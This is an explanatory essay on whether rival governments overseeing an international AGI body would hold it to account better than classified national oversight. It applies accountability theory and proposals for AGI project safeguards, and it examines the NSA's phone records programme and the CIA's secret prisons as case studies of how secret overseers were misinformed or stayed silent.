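# Can rival governments hold an international AI body to account better than secret oversight at home?

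## Accountability to other governments and accountability to citizens

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Private companies build the most advanced systems today, but some writers on AI policy expect governments to become more involved as AI approaches either level. They could work through a secret national project or through an international AI body, which several governments would set up to build, inspect or restrict advanced AI.

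An international AI body or a secret national programme would put great power in a few hands and do much of its work out of public view. National governments already supervise secret programmes through classified oversight, in which a few legislators, judges or officials watch the programme without being allowed to tell the public what they learn. Supporters of an international body argue that governments that distrust each other would watch it more closely than these overseers watch a national programme. Critics reply that voters, courts and the press would lose their direct influence over the work. The two sides often mean different things by "accountability", so the word needs to be defined before their arguments can be compared.

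### Standards, information and sanctions

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met those standards, and to impose sanctions if they have not. This definition fits both governments and international organisations.

An accountability relationship needs three things. The standard is the rule or purpose against which overseers judge conduct, such as a law, a charter or a widely shared norm. The information shows them what the power-holder did. The sanction is a penalty they can impose, such as dismissal, a smaller budget, prosecution or a damaged reputation. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, gives the example of Stalin, who was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet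 legislature. A member who demanded an account from him would not have lived long. The Supreme Soviet could not hold Stalin to account because it had no way to sanction him.

Accountability is also a matter of degree. Keohane points out that an overseer may not know what information to ask for, may not receive all of it, and may impose a sanction that changes nothing. Imposing a sanction often hurts the overseer too, so overseers use sanctions less.

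Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which prevent abuse by requiring several actors to agree before anyone can act. Accountability comes afterwards, when overseers expose an action, judge it and punish it. In the United States, the president's veto is a check, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism. In an AI body, a rule that several governments must approve the release of a model would be a check. An inquiry that ended in the director's dismissal would be accountability, though the prospect of one might deter the director in advance. Coercion is also different from accountability. A state that threatened to bomb a rival's data centre might restrain the rival, but it would not be holding the rival to account unless both had accepted a common standard and the state's right to judge.

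### Vertical and horizontal accountability

The dispute rests on a distinction drawn by the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, who studied countries, many of them in Latin America, that held reasonably fair elections but whose presidents overrode legislatures and judges. *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (O'Donnell, 1998) distinguishes vertical from horizontal accountability. Citizens exercise vertical accountability over officials by voting, speaking, organising and publishing, which lets them reward or denounce those in power. Horizontal accountability operates between parts of the state. It depends on agencies that have the legal power, and in practice the will and the ability, to act against unlawful conduct by other agencies. O'Donnell's examples are legislatures, courts, ombudsmen and audit offices, and their tools range from routine supervision to criminal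 penalties and impeachment.

O'Donnell used "horizontal accountability" for relations between agencies within one state. Applied to a joint body, it means that member governments demand explanations from the body, and from one another inside it, and can impose consequences. Vertical accountability then means answerability to citizens through elections, parliaments, courts and the press. O'Donnell counted courts and parliaments as horizontal, but they are vertical here because citizens have few ways to reach an international body other than through a national court or parliament.

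O'Donnell held that the effectiveness of horizontal accountability depends to a significant degree on vertical accountability, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace one with the other. An audit office that finds wrongdoing gets further when newspapers report it and voters care. He also observed that agencies rarely succeed alone. They need a network that reaches up to the high courts, and presidents such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru were skilled at breaking up such networks by dividing their members. A dominant member of an international body could try the same tactic on the other governments.

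### Who may ask the questions

Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability, which give different answers about who would be entitled to an explanation if an international AI body did something harmful. Power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power under the delegation model, and to those affected by their actions under the participation model. In a democracy these are largely the same people, because voters both choose the government and live under it, but in international organisations they differ. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, answers under the delegation model to the governments that fund it, and Grant and Keohane note that senior officials who badly antagonised the US government have had to resign. Under the participation model, the Bank should answer to the poor people affected by its projects.

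An AI body would face the same split. Under the delegation model, its member governments could question it. Under the participation model, so could anyone whose work, safety or freedom its systems affected, including people in countries that never joined. This second group is very hard to define. Grant and Keohane remark that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They conclude that no global public yet exists that could play the role voters play at home.

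The delegation model can treat the staff of a joint body as agents, who should do what their principals want, or as trustees, who should use their own judgement within the duties of their office. A judge, for example, is a trustee and sometimes has to resist the people who appointed her. An official who refused a member government's instruction because the body's charter forbade it would be acting properly as a trustee, even though an agent should have obeyed.

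Grant and Keohane then list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power-holder to account | What it costs the power-holder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over UN officials |
| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, or office | The executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
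| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | Governments that withhold their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower powers to criminal penalties | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or its price | Lenders who refuse to finance developing countries during a world financial crisis |
| Peer | Similar organisations | The cooperation of others | An independent marine certifier's review of a dispute between Greenpeace and Shell |
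| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | The loss of goodwill towards the United States when it acts alone |

An informed outsider can help test disputed claims. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell planned to sink in the North Sea held 5,000 tons of oil. A certifier with the expertise to check broadly confirmed Shell's far lower estimate.

Keohane's earlier list included an eighth mechanism, elections, which he and Grant left out because global institutions are not subject to them. For a joint AI body, the supervisory and fiscal mechanisms would probably matter most, since governments would sit on its board and pay for it. Grant and Keohane rate both mechanisms as strong in existing multilateral organisations, which they judge more accountable in general than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states. They add that these organisations answer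 mainly to powerful states and that the public takes little part, so both sides of the AI dispute can find support in their assessment.

### The case for mutual suspicion

The argument for rival overseers begins with the weaknesses of a secret national project. Voters and journalists cannot see the project, so they can do little to hold it to account, and supervision falls to the few people with clearance. Those people get most of their information about the project from the project itself. Keohane's warning that an overseer may not know what to ask for applies especially here. Advanced AI makes the problem worse, because a legislator without engineers on staff can hardly judge whether a test result means what the developers claim.

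Cleared overseers also tend to want the project to succeed. They belong to the same state as its managers and fear the same foreign competitors, and they may believe that a scandal would help those competitors. Cutting the budget would punish the managers but also slow work that the overseers think their country needs. Even overseers acting in good faith therefore have a motive to overlook problems.

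Governments that distrust each other have their own scientists and intelligence services, so each can compare the body's account with what it learns elsewhere. Each might also second officials to the body, who would work inside it while still employed by their own government. Keohane observes that people who work closely with power-holders see their behaviour at first hand. Disagreement between governments may also help. Grant and Keohane suggest that a good information system may be easier to establish in world politics than inside states where everyone holds the same opinion on an important issue.

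Suspicion gives rival governments a motive for oversight that national overseers lack. A government that fears another member will turn the body's systems against it has good reason to read the reports closely, send inspectors and object early. O'Donnell recommended something similar within states when he proposed giving opposition parties an important part in directing the agencies that investigate corruption. Both ideas go back to James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, who wanted each office-holder's ambition to counter that of the others. Madison also argued that a larger republic contains more varied interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading other people's rights. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, by Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, draws on that argument to claim that international organisations can strengthen democracy at home, partly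 by restraining special interests.

The last step is sanctions. A member government can vote against the director or the budget, withhold its contribution, or leave and take its money and staff with it. It can also make its findings public. In AI, a few countries have additional leverage because they make equipment that is essential for manufacturing advanced chips. Grant and Keohane think sanctions can work without a central authority to impose them when states have roughly equal power, and they cite the history of international trade rules as evidence.

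The best-known version of this argument about AI comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 26 January 2026), he compares a joint project of democratic countries with a purely American one. "Coalitions are less likely to become authoritarian than a single democratic country," he writes, because the participants will probably demand checks and balances. He gives two reasons. First, "each country will fear disempowerment by other countries". Second, few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random.

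Some invented numbers illustrate the point about the median. Suppose one democratic leader in ten has authoritarian aims, and nine governments run the project with one vote each. If one leader picked at random ran the project instead, there would be a 10% risk that the leader had such aims. The median of the nine leaders has such aims only if at least five of them do. If the leaders' aims are independent, the chance of that is about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100.

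The result assumes that the leaders' aims are independent and that the median leader decides, and both assumptions may well fail. Political moods spread across borders, which links the leaders' aims and would make the true figure higher. MacAskill's own plan has nine founding governments but gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the American president would settle most decisions regardless of what the median leader wanted. This objection weakens his argument about fear less, since a frightened junior partner can still investigate, protest or leave.

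MacAskill presents all this cautiously, calling the note closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and he does not plan to pursue the research further. Among other doubts, he worries that a joint project would be a novel arrangement, could make slow and poor decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the same reasoning more briefly. It considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, and argues that if one participating government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

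### How the argument can fail

Governments that sit together on a board may stop being suspicious of each other. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation within networks of officials from different states, such as central bankers or antiterrorist units, "could easily become collusion" against outsiders. In their view, "diversity among the parties is a precondition for constraint". This is a problem for MacAskill's coalition. Five of his nine founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the others are all democracies. Forethought has a reason for not giving authoritarian governments control. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But the more alike the members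 are, the less they have to fear from each other, and fear was what made them good overseers. A body that included China would have warier members but would be much harder to create.

Members with opposed interests may also trade favours. One government can overlook another's misuse of the body in return for a contract or a vote on an unrelated matter. Rivalry affects what each side demands in such a deal but does not rule it out. Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, make a related criticism of Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik. They argue that multilateral organisations endanger democracy because of how political they are, whereas most critics point to their distance from voters.

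Another problem is domination by the powerful. Grant and Keohane call sanctions the weak point of accountability in world politics because only the powerful can impose them. In early 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the planned American attack on Iraq, but the United States attacked anyway. The same imbalance could let one member or group capture a joint AI body and use it for its own ends. The state hosting the body's staff, computers or facilities would be in the best position to try.

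Even alert and powerful overseers may guard only their own interests. Grant and Keohane point out that shareholders watch managers closely but have little reason to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders. Member governments might likewise stop the body from spying on any of them, but raise no objection when it helped one of them spy on its own citizens. People in countries outside the body would have still less protection, since even democratic governments favour their own nationals.

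Critics also fear that a joint body would add its own secrecy rules to the national classification rules covering what each government contributed. A legislator who asked her government for a document might be told that it belonged to the international body, and the body might reply that it could not release a member's secrets. Immunity, the legal protection that keeps an international organisation from being sued in national courts, could also obstruct a lawsuit.

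Finally, the chain from voter to board is long. Voters elect a parliament or a president, the new government appoints a minister, and the minister instructs a delegate. The delegate casts one vote among several on a board that supervises a director, who manages the staff. Information can be lost at each link on its way up to the voter. Sanctions weaken on the way down, because voters who throw out their government over the body's conduct change only one seat on the board. Responsibility also becomes less clear. Keohane notes that when many people decide together, outsiders struggle to work out whom to blame, and a government that lost a vote could fairly say that the decision was not its own.

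### Dahl's doubt and a reply

Robert Dahl, a leading twentieth-century theorist of democracy, concludes in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens of democratic countries find it notoriously hard to control their own government's major decisions on foreign affairs, so he sees little reason to expect citizens of many countries to gain as much control over a shared system as they now have within their own countries. He calls international organisations "bureaucratic bargaining systems".

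Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who studies the European Union, argues in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004) that Dahl and other critics judge international organisations by the wrong standard. International organisations fall short of an ideal democracy, he says, but so does every real government. Most voters pay little attention to most issues, and democracies deliberately leave some decisions to courts and experts. He would compare international organisations with the national systems they partly replace, and give them the benefit of the doubt if they perform about as well. By that test, he finds the European Union well within the normal range for advanced democracies.

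Moravcsik's reply to Dahl changes the comparison for AI, because the alternative to an international body might be a secret national project under classified oversight. Citizens would have little control over that either, and Dahl's own remark about foreign affairs supports this point. Moravcsik's evidence carries over less well, because the European Union has an elected parliament and, by his account, generally transparent policy-making. A body that guarded the most dangerous AI systems would have to keep many secrets and might not have a parliament. Moravcsik himself warns against generalising too quickly from Europe. He does show that Dahl's objection is not enough by itself to reject a joint body. How each kind of overseer behaves in practice remains an empirical question.

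### Four questions for the cases

Past programmes and organisations offer evidence on that question. Some were secret programmes under national overseers, and others were joint bodies under several governments. The same four questions apply to each.

1. Did the overseers have access? They needed to see conduct for themselves, or to have a source of facts independent of the people under supervision. Reports that the programme wrote about itself count for less.

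2. Were their interests opposed to those of the people they supervised? O'Donnell required overseers to be willing as well as able. Overseers who share the programme's aims, or who profit from its misconduct, may have full access and do nothing with it.

3. Could they impose a consequence? Votes, money, withdrawal, prosecution and exposure all qualify. What matters is whether the overseers could use them at a price they were prepared to pay, and whether anything changed as a result.

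4. Was the interest they defended also the public's? A government can watch a joint body closely, punish it effectively and protect nobody but itself. The answer depends on which abuses the overseers pursued and which they tolerated, and on whether they took up harm to people who had no seat on the board.

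## The NSA's phone records programme and its secret overseers

From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications for the US government, collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned this for certain only in June 2013. Until then, judges, some members of Congress and government inspectors knew about the programme but could not discuss it openly. The programme is therefore a good baseline for classified oversight in a democracy.

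The records resembled an itemised phone bill, showing which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search them for a phone number, a designated official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" linking that number to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on to a third step. The fullest public account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is an independent agency inside the executive branch, and its five members had access to classified files.

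### Who the overseers were

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of eleven federal judges, whom the Chief Justice appoints for seven-year terms. Congress created it in 1978 after learning that presidents had abused wiretapping in the name of national security. Its judges sit in secret and normally hear only the government's side. The court's staff lawyers look for weaknesses in each application, but they do not argue against it as an opposing lawyer would. The judges learned about the programme from the Justice Department's applications and from sworn statements by officials such as the NSA's director.

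The intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress received the court's first order, the government's first application and briefings from the executive branch. Other members of Congress could not read the order or the application.

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate government agencies from inside, could look at the work more directly. In July 2009 five of them published a report on the wider surveillance activities that President George W. Bush had authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They concluded that a temporary response had become more of a permanent tool. The public version did not mention that the NSA was still collecting nearly everyone's call records.

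The judges and the committees relied on the executive branch for their facts, and the inspectors worked for it. None of them had a separate intelligence service to check the NSA's account, whereas a rival government would have one.

### From presidential order to court order

At first Bush authorised the collection himself and renewed it every thirty to forty-five days. Officials told key members of Congress and the surveillance court's presiding judge that the programme existed, but no court had approved it. In 2003 the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive on the law, re-examined the programme and came to doubt that parts of it were legal. After a long dispute inside the administration, Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails, in March 2004. In July Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of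 the surveillance court let it resume under tighter rules and gave her reasons in a long opinion.

Journalists also helped bring the phone records programme before a court. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting the contents of international calls and emails. The phone companies became uneasy about the records they were handing over, and *USA Today* reporters were already investigating those records. The government decided to seek a court order compelling the companies to cooperate. *USA Today* published its story in May 2006, but the government did not confirm it and readers had no documents to check it against.

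The government's application relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law that allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Government lawyers argued that every phone record was relevant because the NSA could find terrorists' calls only by searching everyone's. They did not address Section 215's provision that the FBI, not the NSA, would receive the records. Until late 2008, they also did not tell the court about a privacy law that barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders.

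Judge Malcolm Howard approved the programme on 24 May 2006 in a ten-page order, without an opinion explaining why it was legal. The NSA went on receiving the same records. The court renewed its approval about every ninety days, and none of its judges wrote an opinion justifying the phone programme until August 2013, after the leak. Congress had spent months debating Section 215 before renewing it in March 2006, but the public debate did not cover the government's plan to use it this way.

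### The court finds that it was misinformed

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing of an automated system that compared incoming phone records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of those numbers had passed the court's suspicion test. Officials had told the court under oath that the NSA followed the court's rules. The department promptly reported the violation. The NSA said it had understood the rules to cover only records already "archived" in its databases. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

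Other violations came to light at about the same time. Two analysts had searched the records for 280 foreign numbers without first establishing suspicion. The NSA had also put search results, including information about Americans, in a database that other intelligence agencies could open.

Walton wrote in March 2009 that the NSA had never adequately designed its systems to comply with the court's rules, and that he no longer trusted the government to do its utmost to obey the court's orders. He let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly told him that it was vital to national security, but he barred analysts from searching for any number without the court's prior approval. He lifted that restriction six months later, after the NSA had reviewed its systems and proposed more detailed rules.

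This was the strongest action any secret overseer took against the programme, and the court kept the more detailed rules in its later orders. But the judges had not discovered the problem themselves, and the NSA had already shut down the alert list and begun reviewing its whole system before Walton restricted the searches. For more than two years the judges had renewed their approval while the NSA broke their rules every day, because its officials had described the system wrongly. Walton also had no independent means of testing the claim that the programme was vital. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later tested it, using classified briefings and documents, and could not identify a single threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also found no evidence that any official had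 misled the court in bad faith.

### What Congress and the public heard

Section 215 was temporary, and Congress extended it in 2010 and 2011. Before each vote the executive branch gave the intelligence committees a short briefing paper for other members. Members could read it only in a secure room, for a limited time, and could not take their notes away. They could not consult outside experts, and most could not ask their own staff for help. Officials disclosed in the paper that the programme covered "substantially all" calls handled by certain companies and that there had been compliance problems. They left out Walton's finding about the design of the system, and they did not explain that a single search could expose the calling records of thousands of people. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass the paper on, so members who had joined the House since the 2010 vote could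 not read it.

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew that this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public. He had access and wanted to act, but had no sanction he could lawfully use alone. Members of Congress faced the same limit over the CIA's secret prisons. Clapper later apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer. He stayed in office until 2017, and prosecutors never charged him.

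Because the government kept its monitoring secret, citizens who challenged a related surveillance law could not show that they were being monitored, so the Supreme Court dismissed their case in February 2013.

### The leak and the end of bulk collection

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order obtained from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The order directed part of the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Within months the government had declassified much about the programme, and the surveillance court had published its first opinion defending it.

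The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the *Guardian*'s story. In January 2014 three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The other two disagreed with them about the programme's legality, but all five supported ten further recommendations, including deleting records after three years instead of five. The board could only advise. A year later, Common Dreams (2015), a progressive news site, reported that the board still listed its main recommendation as "Not implemented".

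The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, could now sue because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order covered its calls. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not permit the programme. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, so Congress could not put off a decision. On 2 June it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection that November and left the records with the phone companies.

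The programme had run in secret for about eleven and a half years, the last seven of them with the court's approval. The new law came three days short of two years after the leak.

### What the court's approval rate shows

Critics of the surveillance court often cite the share of government applications it approves, which was over 99% in 2013. In a letter to the Senate that July, Walton (2013), by then the court's presiding judge, explained that this figure counts only final applications. The government submits a draft first and often changes or drops the application after a judge objects. He added that judges in ordinary criminal cases refuse even fewer wiretaps, only five of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012. In October the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted in the previous three months had changed substantively because of its questions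 or decisions.

These figures are good evidence that the judges read the applications, but weaker evidence of independence. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that, by Walton's account, the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which critics could see as working "hand in glove". The comparison with ordinary wiretaps also leaves out later challenges in court. The target of an ordinary search warrant can learn of it and challenge it, but the oversight board believed that no defendant had ever obtained the documents the government used to justify surveillance approved by the secret court.

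The approval rate is even less informative about the phone records, because it counts an order for one suspect's phone the same as an order for nearly every American's calls. It also cannot show whether what the government told the judges was true, which was the problem in 2009. Former judges of the court told the board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual targets, but that opposing arguments would have helped them greatly in deciding on new programmes.

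### Goldsmith's defence of the system

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, defended the American system of oversight in *Power and Constraint* (2012), published a year before the leak. He disagreed with the many critics who believed that the presidency had escaped control after 2001. He argued that reporters had exposed secret programmes, courts had ruled against the government over detention, lawyers and inspectors general had scrutinised policies from inside, and campaign groups had sued. In his view, these pressures forced presidents to change their policies and gave the surviving policies more legitimacy, which helped to explain why Barack Obama kept much of what he inherited from Bush. Goldsmith had taken part in this scrutiny as head of the Office of Legal Counsel during its review of the surveillance programme.

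The history of the phone records supports part of Goldsmith's argument. Government lawyers interrupted the internet collection for about four months in 2004. Newspaper reports helped bring the phone programme under court supervision, and in 2009 the court restricted how analysts used it. But none of this ended the collection of phone records. Each time, the government gave its surveillance a firmer legal basis and continued. That fits his point about legitimacy, but it doesn't answer the objection that collecting everyone's records was itself the abuse.

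The decisions that ended the programme all came after June 2013. Goldsmith's defenders can fairly say that a newspaper story based on a leak is one of the constraints he described. But this story depended on Edward Snowden, a contractor who was willing to break the law and whom the government charged with espionage the same month. Oversight that needs such a leak is hard to rely on. *USA Today* had reported on the records seven years earlier, without documents, and the collection had continued.

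This history supports both sides of the argument over an international AI body. The judges and committees had no independent source of facts, and they feared the same terrorists as the people they supervised. Rival governments are supposed to correct those weaknesses. But a newspaper, an open court and an elected legislature ended the programme, and critics of a joint body fear losing these checks.

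### The overseers in 2025 and 2026

The surveillance court now works somewhat more openly. Since the USA FREEDOM Act, its judges can appoint outside advisers in significant cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes yearly figures on those appointments and the court's decisions in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

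The approval rate still depends heavily on whether final or draft applications are counted. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The courts' own count covers 257 draft applications for surveillance or physical searches, of which the judges granted 157 as submitted, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. The government got less than it first asked for, or got it on different terms, in about 39% of those cases.

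The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes a "rigorous, multi-layered oversight framework" on the web page for its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. Some of that oversight has weakened. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Two of the three sued. Walton, sitting as an ordinary district judge, ruled in May that their dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling that summer. Trump also dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general.

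### What a secret AGI project would inherit

Only some of these overseers would supervise a secret government project to build AGI. The surveillance court rules on surveillance, searches and access to records, so it would have no say in how the project trained or used a model, unless that involved spying that needs the court's approval. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's mandate covers measures against terrorism. Unless Congress passed a new law, supervision would fall mainly to congressional committees, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers.

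*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for an AGI project under the direct control of the US government, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Its main proposal for oversight is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would give binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. At set points, including before training and before staff began using the model, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. Work could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Staff could also raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a separate team would audit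 how the project managed risk.

Several of these measures would address failures in the NSA case. The project would have to prove that a step was safe, whereas Walton let the collection continue largely on the word of officials. The board's experts would be better equipped than judges to question a technical description, and engineers who spotted a problem could report it themselves. The board's decisions would also be binding, unlike the 2014 recommendations.

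The proposal deals much less with the possibility that the people in charge of the project will misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse lists "internal power grabs" among the crises that a geopolitics division should prepare for, alongside the theft of a model and a rival country developing AGI. She also suggests that the project might tolerate a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversible loss of control over AI. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams. A president who wanted to use a well-behaved model against political opponents might pass all of the board's safety checks.

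The president could also influence the board through its membership. Presidents have left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board empty and dismissed its members, and because it only gives advice, the programmes it reviews can continue without it. If the law required an AGI board's approval at each stage, the project would stop when the board had no members. A president who wanted the work to continue would then have a strong reason to fill the seats with people likely to approve it.

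## The CIA's secret prisons and the governments that hosted them

The NSA's overseers were all part of the American state. The CIA's secret prisons also had foreign observers, because from 2002 the CIA ran most of them on other countries' territory. The host governments had no duty to supervise a prison, but they could refuse to have it. American legislators and inspectors did have a duty to supervise the prisons, so we can compare what each group learned and did.

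### How the programme worked

Six days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and secretly detain suspected terrorists. The CIA first judged US military bases the best place to hold them. According to The Rendition Project's *The Evolution of CIA Torture*, senior officials worried that prisons abroad would mean intensive negotiations with host governments, security risks and eventual exposure. They changed their minds in late March 2002, when they were about to capture Abu Zubaydah, whom they took for a senior al-Qaeda figure. At a military base they would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits wartime prisoners. Partly to avoid this outside inspection, they asked Bush to approve a secret site in another country, and he agreed.

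The fullest public account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA held at least 119 people, and at least 26 of them did not meet the standard for detention in Bush's order. Interrogators used what the CIA called "enhanced" techniques on at least 39 of them. They kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, slammed them against walls and waterboarded some. In one case the waterboarding became a "series of near drownings". In November 2002 a prisoner died of suspected hypothermia after officers left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor.

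The committee's Democratic majority wrote the study, and Republicans on the committee rejected much of it. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes their view that it was a "prosecutor's brief", a phrase they took from the CIA's director, John Brennan. The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records but interviewed no CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way. The CIA denied that it had deliberately misled its overseers and defended the value of the intelligence it obtained. The dates of the CIA's briefings are more reliable, since they come largely from the agency's own records.

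### What overseers at home knew

The CIA first told the Senate Intelligence Committee's two leaders about its interrogation techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had already used them. The chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information, but the CIA did not respond, noting internally that he would soon leave the committee. It later resisted an investigation by the vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV. The CIA did not brief the other members until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, nonetheless told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed".

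Much of the executive branch also knew little about the CIA's programme. On White House instructions, the agency gave the secretaries of state and defence no details until September 2003. One CIA email recorded a fear that the secretary of state, Colin Powell, would "blow his stack" if he found out. Justice Department lawyers relied on the CIA's own descriptions when they declared its interrogation techniques legal, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found those descriptions inaccurate in important respects. The surveillance court had likewise relied on the NSA's account of its own systems.

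The CIA's inspector general, its internal investigator, had more effect. He learned of the programme only after the prisoner's death, but his 2004 review led the CIA to suspend the techniques while it sought new legal advice. The CIA suspended them again after Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act in late 2005 and the Supreme Court ruled against the government's military trials in 2006. But in 2005 the director, Porter Goss, asked the inspector general to finish his current reviews before starting more. Hayden later ordered a review of the inspector general's office. In 2008 Congress voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the army's manual, but Bush vetoed the bill.

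### What the hosts knew and whom they told

CIA censors removed the countries' names from the committee's study, but The Intercept (2014) noted that earlier reports by campaign groups, European agencies and journalists had identified most of them. In Europe they were Poland, Romania and Lithuania. Thailand and Afghanistan also had sites.

Political leaders in the host countries generally knew that the prisons existed, while the CIA kept the locations from two US secretaries of state. In two countries where it was negotiating for new sites, the CIA told local officials not to inform the American ambassador. The host countries' leaders did little to restrain the CIA with what they knew, and many had reasons to keep quiet. The CIA gave foreign officials millions of dollars in cash to win or keep their support, and its headquarters encouraged its stations to draw up "wish lists" of financial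 aid for them.

A host government could also know that a prison existed without knowing what happened inside it. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, Poland's president at the time, admitted in December 2014 that he had let the CIA use a site, but said he had not known of any torture. Host governments might have learned more by demanding inspections, but that would have made it harder to deny everything later.

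The host countries' parliaments learned even less. When reports of the prisons appeared in 2005, a Polish parliamentary committee investigated behind closed doors and published no findings, and the government announced only that nothing untoward had turned up. A committee of Romania's senate reported that it had found no secret prisons. In Lithuania, a parliamentary inquiry in 2009 found that the security service had helped the CIA equip two sites. The service's chiefs had not told the president or the prime minister what the sites were for, so even the country's leaders may not have known. The inquiry could not establish whether the CIA had held anyone there.

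The secrecy badly confused even the American government. In 2004 the State Department ordered its ambassador in one country to demand that the government there let the Red Cross see all its detainees. That government was secretly holding some of them for the CIA.

### How the prisons came to light and closed

On 2 November 2005 Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was hiding and interrogating important captives at a Soviet-era compound in Eastern Europe. Her article was among the work honoured by the Pulitzer Prizes the following year. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the *Post* agreed not to name the Eastern European countries because senior US officials had asked it not to. Withholding the names protected the CIA and also protected the host governments from their own voters. Governments across the region issued denials, but the US government had not, according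 to NPR's *Secret CIA Prisons Raise Human Rights Concerns* (2005). Within days Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania as likely hosts.

Two European inquiries followed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the European Union, appointed Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, to lead one. He had a tiny staff and could not compel testimony, so he relied on flight records and anonymous accounts from intelligence officers. In 2007 he concluded that the CIA had run prisons in Poland and Romania. A committee of the European Parliament counted at least 1,245 CIA flights through European airspace or airports between late 2001 and late 2005, and criticised governments for failing to cooperate. Neither inquiry could punish anyone, but both gathered evidence that lawyers later used in court.

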